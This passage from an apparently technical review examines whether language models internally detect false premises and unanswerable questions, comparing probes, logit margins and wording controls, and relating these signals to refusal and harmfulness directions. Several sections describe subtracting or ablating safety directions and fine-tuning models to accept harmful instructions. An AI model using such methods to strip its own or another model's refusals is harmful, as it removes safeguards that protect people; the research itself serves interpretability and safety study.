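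Slobodkin and colleagues then trained linear probes on the last layer at the first token of the response. With the ordinary prompt, the probes' F1 ranged from 75.5 to 90.4. Some of these scores are only a little higher than a detector would get by calling every question unanswerable. Such a detector has perfect recall, and its precision is the share p of questions that are unanswerable, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). On Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches, 69% of the test questions were unanswerable, so this detector would score about 82, and the probes scored 86 to 87. On SQuAD, where half the questions were unanswerable, it would score 67, and the probes scored 83 to 90.

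The study's baseline was a probe on the initial embedding of the same token, which scored at most 48. That embedding represents one token without its context, so the baseline can't show whether the wording of the questions and passages reveals the label. Probes trained on one dataset still worked on the others, though less well, and this result is more informative than the baseline.

In plots of the activations, the unanswerable questions that a model had answered lay between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it had recognised. Some signal was therefore present even when the model answered, although a varying tendency to abstain would produce the same pattern. When the researchers removed the linear separation from the first token in the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2, its F1 fell from 50 to 31, so the model evidently used some of this information. Accuracy on answerable questions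 also fell by five points, so the removal did some general damage.

These models only had to compare a question with the text in front of them. A false premise about the world is harder to detect, because the model has to recall the contradicting fact.

### What word counts can explain

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Its first experiments used SelfAware, a dataset of 1,032 unanswerable and 2,337 answerable questions introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023). The unanswerable questions include "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" and others about personal taste, the existence of aliens and the origin of God. Few of them have a clearly false premise, and the right response to most is to abstain.

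Wagner asked each model up to 300 of these questions, told it to answer in a few words, and recorded its activations at the last token of the prompt, before it answered. Linear probes separated new unanswerable questions from answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99.

Wagner then trained a classifier on the words in each question, ignoring their order and without using the language model. It scored 0.87, which is possible because the two kinds of question come from different sources. Yin and colleagues collected the unanswerable ones from sites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks, and took the answerable ones from three existing question-answering datasets. They chose the answerable questions that were closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones, but people who ask questions on Quora write differently from people who write quiz questions. Most of the success of a probe with an AUROC of 0.98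 may therefore come from differences in genre, much as the perfect score of the probe for types of reasoning in the previous section may have come from the layout of three datasets.

One of Wagner's results seems to show that the probe is at least not detecting uncertainty. Wagner divided the answerable questions into those Gemma 2 2B got right and those it got wrong. On a standardised scale, the model's average confidence was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. The probe's average scores for the same three groups were 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90. So the model was about as unsure of its wrong answers as of its answers to unanswerable questions, but the probe gave similar scores to the answerable questions whether the model got them right or wrong. This was still true when Wagner left the wrongly answered questions out of the probe's training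 data.

The probe is clearly not just predicting whether the model will be wrong. However, the questions Gemma got right and those it got wrong come from the same three datasets, so a probe that detected where a question came from would also group them together.

To test Gemma 2 2B's probe on wording unlike SelfAware's, Wagner applied it to templated questions about real or invented countries. The probe scored 0.76 without further training, which suggests that it detects more than Quora vocabulary. But the model's confidence alone scored 0.90, because the model was less confident in its answers about invented countries, so the probe added nothing here.

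### False premises in questions from Reddit

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) avoids much of the problem with genre because all 8,466 of its questions come from one Reddit forum, where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions have a false premise. One person asked, "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", but power plants don't store current. Another asked how martial artists can punch a cement block without breaking a hand, which wrongly assumes that the blocks are strong.

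Annotators read the most upvoted comment under each question and judged whether it identified a false premise, so they did not have to establish the facts themselves. Two annotators labelled each question, and a third settled disagreements.

Wagner drew 500 questions with false premises and 500 without from CREPE's test portion, leaving out any longer than 300 characters. The models again had to answer in a few words. Wagner tested the detectors on half of the questions. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models for each detection method, with SelfAware results where they exist.

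| What the detector uses | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Confidence in the answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is right | 0.62–0.78 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | – | 0.43–0.67 |
| Activations, trained probe | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
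| Activations, difference of means | – | 0.74–0.78 |
| Activations, probe trained on SelfAware | – | 0.65–0.70 |

"Confidence in the answer" combines the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote with the entropy of its first token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible first tokens. Wagner trained a classifier on these two numbers in the same way as on the activations, so that the comparison would be between two trained detectors.

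For the three rows that involve asking, Wagner asked the model a yes-or-no question and used the probability it gave to "yes" or "no" as the score. The model could therefore do well without answering correctly, as long as it gave "yes" a somewhat higher probability for false premises than for sound ones when asked whether the premise was mistaken.

The word classifier fell from 0.87 on SelfAware to 0.59 on CREPE, and the trained probes fell from about 0.98 to about 0.71. Wagner concludes that most of the near-perfect separation on SelfAware was specific to that dataset. A moderate signal remains on CREPE, where the probes still score well above the word classifier.

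Output confidence was close to useless for detecting false premises, because it was about as high on those questions as on sound ones. This counts against the simplest form of the idea that probes detect how settled an answer is. If a false premise spread a model's probability over several answers, the entropy of its first token should usually be higher, and a detector could use that. But Wagner did not sample several responses to each question, so the experiment doesn't measure that spread directly.

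Asking the model about the premise was the strongest alternative to the probes, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.67 in four of the models. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, because it called nearly every question sound. With about 250 test questions of each kind, an AUROC near 0.7 is uncertain by plus or minus 0.04 to 0.05. The trained probe beat the best form of asking by only 0.04 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-14B, which could be chance. The difference-of-means direction beat it by 0.08 to 0.17 across all five models.

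The difference of means did better than the trained probe, even though it is cruder. As the previous sections explained, the best linear detector also accounts for how much activations vary within each group. But training a probe means setting thousands of weights from about 500 questions, and some of them will fit accidents of the sample. A difference of means requires only two averages, so it has less opportunity to overfit.

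### Stronger controls for wording

The word classifier's 0.59 is a lower bound on how much wording can explain in CREPE, because the classifier ignores word order and learned from only a few hundred questions. Yu, Min and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on 3,462 labelled questions without comments or other evidence. It reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two kinds of question) of 66.9, compared with 47.8 for random guessing.

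These scores aren't on the same scale as AUROC, but they show that the text of a question reveals a good deal about its label. Yu, Min and colleagues attribute the result to bias in the questions. But RoBERTa may have learned some of the relevant facts from its training text, in which case it was detecting false premises in much the same sense as the probe. A pretrained text model is therefore a stronger control than word counts but harder to interpret.

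Experiments on other tasks show that the choice of control can change the result. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used probes to predict, from the first 48 tokens of a response, whether the model's eventual answer would be correct. Among responses that had not yet stated an answer, predictions from activations scored 0.758 and predictions from word frequencies scored 0.641. When the comparison also included a fine-tuned language model, the activations no longer beat every text-only method.

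*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that used only features of the question. For predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer a factual question correctly, the probe beat the best classifier by at most 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. For predicting whether the model would decline to answer or make something up, the probe's lead was 7 points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16 in Gemma 2 2B. Activations can therefore improve prediction a lot for one target and almost not at all for another, even in the same model and on the same questions.

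A more demanding test uses prompts whose wording points to the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for a different task, predicting which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 misleading requests, probes in two 8-billion-parameter models were fully right 60 and 62% of the time, while classifiers based on words, phrases or sentence embeddings were right 36 to 39% of the time. An equivalent set for false premises would contain confused-sounding questions with no false premise and well-informed-sounding questions with one. If a probe still outperformed RoBERTa on that set, wording would be a much less plausible explanation for its lead.

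### How far the comparison holds behaviour fixed

In a related pilot, Wagner looked for explicit challenges in Llama-3.1-8B's short answers to 120 of the false-premise questions, all from the half not used to train the probe. Wagner found none, either there or in the answers to 120 sound questions. With no challenges in 120 answers, the true rate is probably below about 2.5%. By the calculation used earlier for detectors that read only the response, explicit challenges could give an AUROC of at most about (0.025 + 1)/2, or 0.51, compared with the probe's 0.73.

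For this model, the experiment nearly holds behaviour fixed. The model responded to nearly all the false premises with the same visible behaviour as to the sound ones, so the probe can't have succeeded simply by detecting which questions the model was about to contest. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same zeros. The pilot did not cover the other three models.

Wagner's finding of "none" depends on what counts as a challenge. The detector required a recognisable phrase that denies the premise, so it could easily miss an implicit correction, such as answering the question about power plants with "It's generated on demand". Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, used another language model to grade responses from one to five on how well they dealt with the premise. They found that models given no special instructions rarely reject false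 premises on CREPE and three other datasets. This broadly agrees with Wagner's result, but it is safer to conclude that models rarely challenge false premises than that they never do.

The prompt also helped produce the zero. A model that must answer in a few words, with a limit of 24 tokens, has little room to explain what is wrong with a question. This suits a test of whether a signal exists, because it keeps behaviour nearly constant, but it is less useful for estimating how often the model would accommodate the same premises in ordinary conversation, where it might correct more of them.

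The comparison also doesn't show whether the model was more inclined to object to some questions than to others. Wagner took one response per question, always choosing the most probable token, so the data can't show how often the model would correct each premise over repeated attempts. Some indirect evidence suggests that such an inclination would not explain the probe's score. When Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to point out false assumptions, it contested many of the sound questions too, so its readiness to object seems a poor indicator of which premises are false.

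### Missing from the answer or missing from the probabilities

Even if two questions get the same kind of answer, the model may give different probabilities to the answers it didn't choose. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (September 2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli found a clear case, though their task tested logical validity, not false premises. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not".

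The model said YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on its activations still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The arguments came in 30 logical structures, and each test used a structure that was absent from the probe's training data.

If they had stopped there, the result would have looked like strong evidence of knowledge that the model kept out of its output. But they also measured the margin

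m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

With only these two answers allowed, the model outputs YES whenever the margin m is positive. Computing m requires no training and no access to the model's inner layers, and m separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Most of what the probe detected was therefore already in the output probabilities.

For example, suppose the margin m is 3 and 5 for two valid conclusions and 1 and 2 for two invalid ones. All four margins are positive, so the model says YES four times. But both valid conclusions have higher margins than both invalid ones, so the margin has an AUROC of 1.0, and moving the cut-off from zero to 2.5 would make every answer correct.

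In Qwen3-0.6B, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the cut-off to a value chosen on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt similarly raised accuracy to 82% and brought the average margin down to about zero, while the ranking of the conclusions stayed largely the same.

The probe still scored 0.076 higher than the margin, so some information did not reach this particular output. The gap shrank to 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 in the 8-billion one, and the margin scored about 0.98 in both. In a second task, the model read a series of an ant's moves and had to say whether a stated final position was correct. On short routes, the probe scored 0.704 and the margin 0.587, so the gap was larger, but the signal was much weaker. On longer routes, which the model could not follow, both scored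 close to chance.

Wording mattered here as well. A probe on activations from the conclusion without the premises scored 0.817, so many invalid conclusions must have been recognisable as implausible sentences. When the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, the probe scored 0.592 on the conclusion alone and 0.915 on the full argument. The model evidently checked the conclusion against the premises to some extent, but less than the headline figure of 0.964 suggests.

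These results show that output probabilities can carry information that the chosen answer does not. Qwen3-0.6B gives the same answers for true and false cases, but its probabilities clearly differ between them. Slobodkin and colleagues found something similar in 2023. When they kept several of the most probable responses to an unanswerable question, instead of only the top one, they more often found one that identified the question as unanswerable.

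It is difficult to show that information is entirely absent from a model's output probabilities, because the model gives a logit to every token in its vocabulary. Qwen3-1.7B, which Kazei studied, has a final vector of 2,048 entries and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. One could in general recover the whole final vector from that many logits. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examines how much of a model's internal information survives in fewer logits. Anyone who claims that the output lacks a signal therefore has to specify which part of the output they checked.

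Wagner's confidence measures show that the model's confidence in its answer carries almost none of the false-premise signal. Asking the model whether the premise is sound is closely comparable to the YES–NO margin, and the results are skewed in the same way. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average probability of 0.93 of being sound, and gave questions with false premises 0.84. It would therefore accept most false premises at the usual cut-off of 0.5. But AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, and it was only 0.64 for this measure in that model, compared with 0.77 for the difference of means. A badly placed cut-off therefore explains much less of the gap than it did for logical validity.

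The experiments don't match exactly, because Villuri and colleagues took the probe's activations and the margin from the same prompt, whereas Wagner took activations from the original question and the yes-or-no probabilities from a new one. A closer test would use only the original question and compare the probability of openings such as "Actually" or "It isn't" with that of openings that answer directly. If those probabilities separated the questions as well as the probe did, the signal would be present in the model's output probabilities even though it was missing from its answers.

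### The strength of the signal for natural false premises

If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.78 means that a detector that caught half of the false premises would also flag 14 to 24% of the sound questions. At the 0.98 typical of SelfAware, it would flag about 0.2%. The signal for natural false premises is therefore measurable but too weak to classify individual questions reliably.

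Errors in CREPE's labels probably make the signal look weaker than it is. Whether a question has a false premise is often debatable. For example, annotators disagreed about whether asking how executives can sit on the boards of several large companies assumes that boards handle daily business. People who could search the web but not see the top comment reached a macro-F1 of 70.9, compared with 85.1 for those who saw it. When Yu, Min and colleagues examined 44 of the errors made without the comment, they attributed 11% to wrong labels and 43% to disagreements they considered inherent in the task.

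If a share e of the labels in each group is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then a detector with a true AUROC of A will appear to have

0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5)

If 15% of the labels were wrong, a figure chosen only for illustration, a perfect detector would score 0.85, and an observed score of 0.78 would correspond to a true score of 0.90. The same correction would raise the score for asking the model about the premise from 0.67 to 0.74. Label errors could therefore make the signal look weaker than it is, but they would not explain why the activations did better than the model's own verdict.

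The signal barely changed with model size. The trained probe scored 0.70 in the 2-billion-parameter model, 0.71 in the 14-billion-parameter model, and 0.69 to 0.73 in the models between them. The difference of means rose only from 0.74 to 0.78. It scored 0.08 higher than the best way of asking the model in the smallest model and 0.11 higher in the largest, so the gap between activations and output did not close with size, whereas for logical validity it nearly did.

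Five models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in family as well as size. Wagner also ran the three largest with compressed weights. In a check on Qwen2.5-3B, using 8-bit weights made almost no difference, but the 14-billion-parameter model used 4-bit weights. All five models answered without writing out any reasoning first. Wagner makes no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more and notes that larger models may be better at assessing themselves when asked.

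## Whether the signal belongs to the refusal mechanism

The signal that Wagner found for natural false premises could still be part of whatever makes a model decline requests. This is hard to rule out because many studies count any reply that withholds an answer as a refusal. But correcting a false premise, abstaining for lack of an answer and refusing a harmful request depend on different information. A model can correct the premise of the Einstein question only if it has a fact that contradicts that premise. It can abstain with only some indication that it has no answer. Refusal depends on treating the request as harmful, which a model can do even when every premise is true and it has the answer.

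The replies can still look alike. "I can't tell you when he won it, because he didn't" is a correction that opens like a refusal. If adding a direction to a model's activations raises the share of "refusals" from 10% to 60%, and the scorer counts all three kinds of reply as refusals, the extra 50 points could be corrections, admissions of ignorance, safety refusals or a mixture. Such a study can show that a direction stops the model from answering, but not that recognising a false premise works through the safety mechanism.

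### Harm and refusal at two tokens

Research on harmful requests has gone furthest in separating what a model recognises from what it does. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied the chat models Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A chat model receives the user's instruction followed by a few fixed tokens, which mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The researchers read the residual stream at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. The model has processed the full instruction by both positions, so any difference between them arises at the fixed tokens.

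Leaving out the tokens that follow the instruction reduced refusals of harmful instructions from 100% to 85% in Llama2, from 96% to 59% in Llama3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. The unfamiliar prompt format may explain some of the drop, but the result suggests that refusal is often determined only after the instruction has ended.

Because harm and refusal usually go together, Zhao and colleagues examined the exceptions: harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Llama3, for instance, refused to explain how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy. For an exception with activation h, they computed

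s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

where μ₁ is the average activation for refused harmful instructions and μ₂ the average for accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the instruction, accepted harmful instructions were mostly closer to μ₁ and refused harmless ones to μ₂, so the activations grouped by harm. At the last token of the prompt, the pattern reversed and they grouped by response.

Similar wording may have contributed to the first pattern. The refused harmless instructions came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions with alarming words such as "kill", and the pool used for μ₂ also included XSTest questions. But wording can't easily explain why the same instructions changed groups a few tokens later.

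The researchers then computed two difference-of-means directions, one for harmfulness (harmful minus harmless, at the end of the instruction) and one for refusal (refused minus accepted, at the end of the prompt). In Llama2, the cosine between them averaged about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction still made Llama3 refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. It was much less effective in Llama2 and Qwen2, so a stronger harmfulness signal does not always cause refusal.

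Since both directions can cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which detecting harm and tending to refuse should produce opposite answers. They followed each instruction with a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to reply "Certainly" if the answer was yes and "No" otherwise. The table shows the general pattern.

| Instruction | Change to the activations | Answer |
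|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | Shifts to Certainly |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | Mostly stays No |
| Harmless | Refusal direction subtracted | Tends towards Certainly |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | Shifts to No |
| Harmful | Refusal direction subtracted | Mostly stays Certainly |

The results for the harmfulness direction are persuasive. The direction that makes a model refuse an ordinary instruction makes it answer "Certainly" here, so it can't merely promote the words of a refusal. The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret, because "No" in this task is an answer and not a refusal. A direction that only promoted negative words would also keep the answer at "No", however the model represented harm. Subtracting the refusal direction pushed the model towards classifying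 harmless instructions as harmful. That makes little sense as a change of judgement, but we would expect it if the direction acts on the words.

The researchers also added the two directions to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only before the extra question, but the refusal direction to the whole prompt, because it had almost no effect when limited to the instruction. In a further check that partly controls for this difference, they took harmful-minus-harmless directions from several token positions and added each one in the same place, before the question. In Qwen2 and Llama3, the direction from the end of the instruction was the most effective at producing "Certainly".

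Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to accept harmful instructions, using between 50 and 400 examples. It began accepting harmful instructions that were not in the training data, but its harmfulness scores at the end of the instruction hardly changed. After fine-tuning, the refusal direction, which is the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless instructions at the end of the prompt, still caused refusals when added to the activations, although the effect weakened slightly with more training examples. Because the model accepted both kinds of instruction, the activations at this position must contain more than information about the response the model is about to give. Models sometimes fail to refuse a request even though their activations still indicate that it is harmful.

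Different categories of harm have different harmfulness directions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the corresponding figure for refusal directions was 0.89. Subtracting the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence made the model answer "No" for all harmful instructions in that category, but subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32% of them. The model may therefore recognise harm through several related signals that lead to a more uniform refusal. A similar structure for false premises would fit the large differences Du and Hu found between kinds of fault.

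### Ambiguity, ignorance and harm compared

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons for withholding an answer: an ambiguous question, a question beyond the model's knowledge, and a harmful request. They built pairs of prompts that share a template. "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" becomes ambiguous without the year. "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" becomes unanswerable when the title is replaced with an invented one, *Starlight Reverie*. A request for a tutorial on picking a lock becomes harmless when the topic is changed to drafting a weekly meal plan. Another language model, Kimi-K3, wrote the replacements and checked the pairs. For each reason, they computed a difference-of-means direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others, mainly using Qwen3-4B.

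Directions from these pairs changed the model's abstention rate more than directions from independently collected questions did, but some pairs match more closely than others. Removing a year from a question about a film keeps the topic the same, while replacing a lock with a meal plan changes it. The safety direction may therefore encode a lot of information about topic.

The questions meant to test the limits of knowledge are false-premise questions, because each presupposes that an invented thing exists. One question was who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth, and Qwen3-4B's answer was that Pineworth was "not a real nation". This answer corrects the premise, though Itai and colleagues treat it as an abstention. Their knowledge direction is therefore close to a direction for recognising one kind of false premise, although an unfamiliar name may be enough to trigger it, as with Norlandia.

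At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine similarity was 0.190 between the knowledge and safety directions, 0.163 between ambiguity and knowledge, and 0.092 between ambiguity and safety. These overlaps are small but probably not due to chance.

Steering showed that the overlap can affect behaviour, though unevenly. The ambiguity direction changed how often the model abstained on prompts about invented things, but not on harmful requests. The knowledge and safety directions each affected responses to all three kinds of prompt, while random directions of the same length had no clear effect. In one example, Qwen3-4B first replied that it didn't recall an invented film character. With the safety direction subtracted, it named an actress who had supposedly played her.

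The model's written reasoning also changed, from not recalling the character to calling her one of the main characters. This seems to conflict with the finding that subtracting a refusal direction leaves a model's judgement of harm intact. But one example can't show that the safety direction affects recognition, because a model may write reasoning to fit an answer it was already likely to give.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found far more overlap: in six models, the cosine between the knowledge and safety directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, compared with the 0.19 that Itai and colleagues reported. They used 213 sets of four prompts on a common topic: one about an invented or otherwise unsupported subject, one that was harmful or sensitive, and an acceptable version of each.

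The choice of prompts could explain much of the difference. Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models declined both of the problem prompts and answered both of the acceptable ones. Both directions therefore contain the full difference between declining and answering. Suppose that an invented subject adds a vector p to the activations, harm adds q, and being about to decline adds c. The two directions are then p + c and q + c. If the three vectors are at right angles, p and q have length 1 and c has length k, the cosine is

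cos(p + c, q + c) = k² / (1 + k²)

A k between about 1.5 and 2 gives the observed range. The models could produce these cosines even if they represented invented subjects and harm in completely unrelated ways. Each cosine also comes from the layer where it was highest, whereas Itai and colleagues compare directions from different layers.

Probe results confirm that the two signals are not interchangeable. Probes trained on safety prompts classified 80 to 86% of knowledge prompts correctly, but those trained on knowledge prompts classified only 58 to 63% of safety prompts correctly, where chance is 50%. The knowledge-trained probes may have learned to detect invented names, which harmful prompts about real targets don't contain. Son and colleagues conclude that a shared mechanism first commits the model to declining and that later layers specify the reason. Even if they are right, the shared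 mechanism concerns the response, so their conclusion doesn't establish that the refusal mechanism is also what recognises the fault in the prompt.

### How an abstention begins

Kazei examines small models' abstentions on factual questions, which Kazei calls refusals, separately from safety. The 784 questions cover science, history, culture and cinema, and they range from well-known facts to obscure ones and events after the models' knowledge cutoff (the date when their training data ends). Qwen3-1.7B abstained on 147 questions and answered 402 wrongly. Nearly all of its abstentions began with a phrase about its knowledge cutoff.

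All 147 abstentions were on questions about events after that date, so a classifier could partly predict them from the years in the questions. But when Kazei compared only such questions, the probe's lead over the question-text baseline rose from 7.4 to 9.6 percentage points. In Llama 3.2 3B, the lead was a negligible 2.2 points on these questions but 18 and 25 points on two other datasets. The activations can therefore predict an abstention even when the question text is a poor predictor, though this depends on the model and the dataset.

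Kazei computed an abstention direction from the same Qwen3-1.7B activations both as the difference of means between abstentions and wrong answers and as the weights of a linear probe trained to separate the two. The resulting directions were 63° apart (cosine about 0.45). The wrong answers included 156 to questions about earlier events, while the abstentions included none, so the difference of means partly reflected topic and date. The probe direction was more specific to abstention.

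Two further directions came from the model's output. One was a vector optimised to make the model open with an abstention phrase, and the other came from a feature associated with such openings. Their cosine similarities with the directions derived from activations were only 0.09 to 0.27, although all the directions concern the same behaviour in the same model.

In a steering experiment, Kazei took questions the model had answered wrongly and added the probe direction once, at the last token of the prompt. When the added vector was nearly as long as the activation itself, 97% of the new replies opened like an abstention, but only 30% ended as one. The other replies that opened this way went on to give an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations also produced abstentions about a third of the time. The direction therefore seems to control how a reply begins, and scoring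 only the opening would have made its control over abstention look almost complete.

Pushing the model strongly away from abstention turned 77% of abstentions into wrong answers but left 93% of correct answers correct. In this model, suppressing abstention does not bring out hidden knowledge or destroy what the model knows.

Kazei contrasts Qwen3-1.7B, which seems to attempt an answer by default, with earlier findings on Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, where abstaining is the default and recognising a known name suppresses it. Either mechanism could work as intended and still not respond to the Einstein question, which contains no recent date or unfamiliar name. Kazei did not test whether the abstention direction is the same as the one for safety refusals.

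### Several directions and one cosine

Safety refusal also involves more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for sets of perpendicular directions in which every combination with non-negative weights controls refusal. They tested each set by ablating 256 randomly chosen combinations, and found sets of up to five directions that worked in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they examined. A model's refusals can therefore be changed through directions other than the one Arditi and colleagues found.

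A low cosine with one refusal direction consequently leaves open a large overlap with the rest. Let r₁ to r₅ be five perpendicular refusal directions of length one, and let c₁ to c₅ be their cosines with a recognition direction d. If none of these is negative, the combination closest to d has a cosine of

√(c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + c₄² + c₅²)

Du and Hu's average of 0.087 is only one of the five terms. The total would be 0.19 if all five were 0.087, but at least 0.6 if one of the others were 0.6. The first cosine does not determine which total is closer to the truth.

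A low cosine also may not show that two directions are distinct. In Qwen3-1.7B, two estimates of a direction for the same behaviour can have a cosine as low as 0.09, about the same as Du and Hu's figure for recognition and refusal. Du and Hu's comparison is more consistent, however, because they used the difference of means for both directions.

Two directions can have a moderate cosine because they were computed against the same comparison group, even if they share no refusal mechanism. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and other non-compliance, and most of the cosines between them in Gemma-2-9B were 0.4 to 0.6. For ten of the kinds, they subtracted the average activation for the same pool of benign prompts. If the averages for two kinds of declined prompt are as far from each other as each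 is from the benign average, the three averages form an equilateral triangle. The angle at the benign corner is then 60°, which gives a cosine of 0.5, so the shared comparison group could account for the typical values.

Interventions are more informative here. When Joad and colleagues added any of the 11 directions, the models declined more prompts, both harmful and benign, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the reply. But when they ablated the safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, while the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, had no determinable answer, exceeded their abilities or treated them as human. Treating a chatbot as human can involve a false premise, such as that it has a body, so at least some responses to false premises don't depend on the safety direction. However, the classifier scored all non-compliance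 as refusal, so its figures don't show how many of these replies corrected the premise.

### From harm to false premises

The work on harmfulness shows that a model can represent a property of a request and still respond as if it were absent. Its methods can also be used to study false premises. Du and Hu and Wagner took activations at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that the coming response had the greater influence. The last token of the question itself might be an easier place to separate a false-premise signal from behaviour.

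An equivalent test would compare the exceptions, which are false premises that the model goes along with and true premises that it challenges. Wagner's short answers contained no detected challenges to true premises, but telling a model to point out false assumptions can produce them. Researchers could also adapt the harm question by asking, "Does this question assume anything false?" A direction that registers falsehood should make the model favour "Certainly", whereas one that only promotes disagreement should make it favour "No".

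The claim that false premises work the same way as harm is still an analogy. Harm is often apparent from the request, and developers train models specifically to refuse harmful requests, usually in stock phrases. A model can detect the error about Einstein's prize only if it recalls the right fact, and corrections have no standard opening. The harmfulness signal persisted after training on 400 examples, but this is weak evidence that a false-premise signal would too, because recall of a single fact may be easier to disrupt than recognition of a broad category such as harm.

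The more direct evidence points to partial overlap. Subtracting a safety direction made Qwen3-4B abstain less on questions about invented things. Other models still declined many requests that treated them as human after a safety direction was ablated. Recognising a false premise may therefore be separate from refusing, even if the two share some of the later steps that withhold an answer. But these experiments did not test questions that get one detail wrong about a familiar subject, such as the question about Einstein's prize. A good reply to that question corrects the detail and can still give the date, so it may not need a mechanism for withholding answers.

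## Whether changing the signal changes the response

When a probe finds information about a false premise, later layers of the model may or may not use it. They may instead use something that usually accompanies it, such as a tendency to object, in which case the probe detects a by-product. Steering and ablation can help distinguish these possibilities.

### What steering and ablation can show

If adding a direction to the activations makes a model object to a question with no false premise, later layers respond to that direction. This doesn't show that the model normally relies on it, because researchers can push activations further than any real prompt does. A better test of normal use is to subtract the direction from the activations when the prompt has a false premise that the model would otherwise correct. If the correction disappears, and subtracting a random vector of the same length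 doesn't have this effect, the correction probably depended on that direction or one close to it. Ablation tests the same dependence without researchers having to choose how much to subtract.

Failed interventions are harder to interpret. The researcher may have edited a layer or token after other components had already read the information from it. Copies of the information may survive along other directions. The edit may be too weak to change a response that was already very likely, or the direction may be good for detecting false premises but poor for steering, as Sadeghi and Becker found for other concepts. A null result is therefore evidence only against the kind of edit tested, at the places and strengths tested. Only null results across a wide range of edits would make it likely that the model doesn't use the signal at all.

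Even a successful intervention may not make a model any better at recognising false premises. Suppose that a model contests a prompt when its tendency to object, z, exceeds a threshold, and that z is a weighted sum of the activations, w · h. Steering then gives

z′ = w · (h + a·d) = z + a(w · d)

The added term is the same for every prompt. If two sound prompts have tendencies of 1 and 2, two faulty ones have 4 and 5, and the threshold is 6, the model contests none of them. Adding 3 to each tendency makes it contest both faulty prompts and neither sound one. Adding 6 makes it contest all four.

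The ranking of the prompts never changes, so steering here has the same effect as lowering the threshold. That can be useful when the threshold is badly placed, as it was for the logical arguments that Qwen3-0.6B always accepted, but it doesn't make the model better at telling faulty prompts from sound ones. In a real model, the layers after the edit are not linear, so the ranking can change. To check, a researcher has to apply the same edit to both kinds of prompt and count false challenges as well as corrections.

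### A direction chosen for its effect

Lavi, Milo and Geva obtained some of the strongest control over abstention in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. They gave Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B questions about passages, half of which did not contain the answer, and told the models to reply "unanswerable" in those cases. They computed difference-of-means directions at every layer and at each of the fixed tokens between the question and the response. They then added each candidate direction to the activations for a separate set of questions and computed

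ψ = mean[log p − log(1 − p)]

where p is the probability that the response begins with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". For each model and dataset, they kept the direction with the highest score.

The chosen direction clearly affects the response. At the highest strength, adding it made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, averaged over two models and four datasets, while subtracting it reduced this to 19.4%. The main experiment did not test random vectors for comparison, but general damage to the model would be unlikely to raise abstention when the direction is added and lower it when the direction is subtracted.

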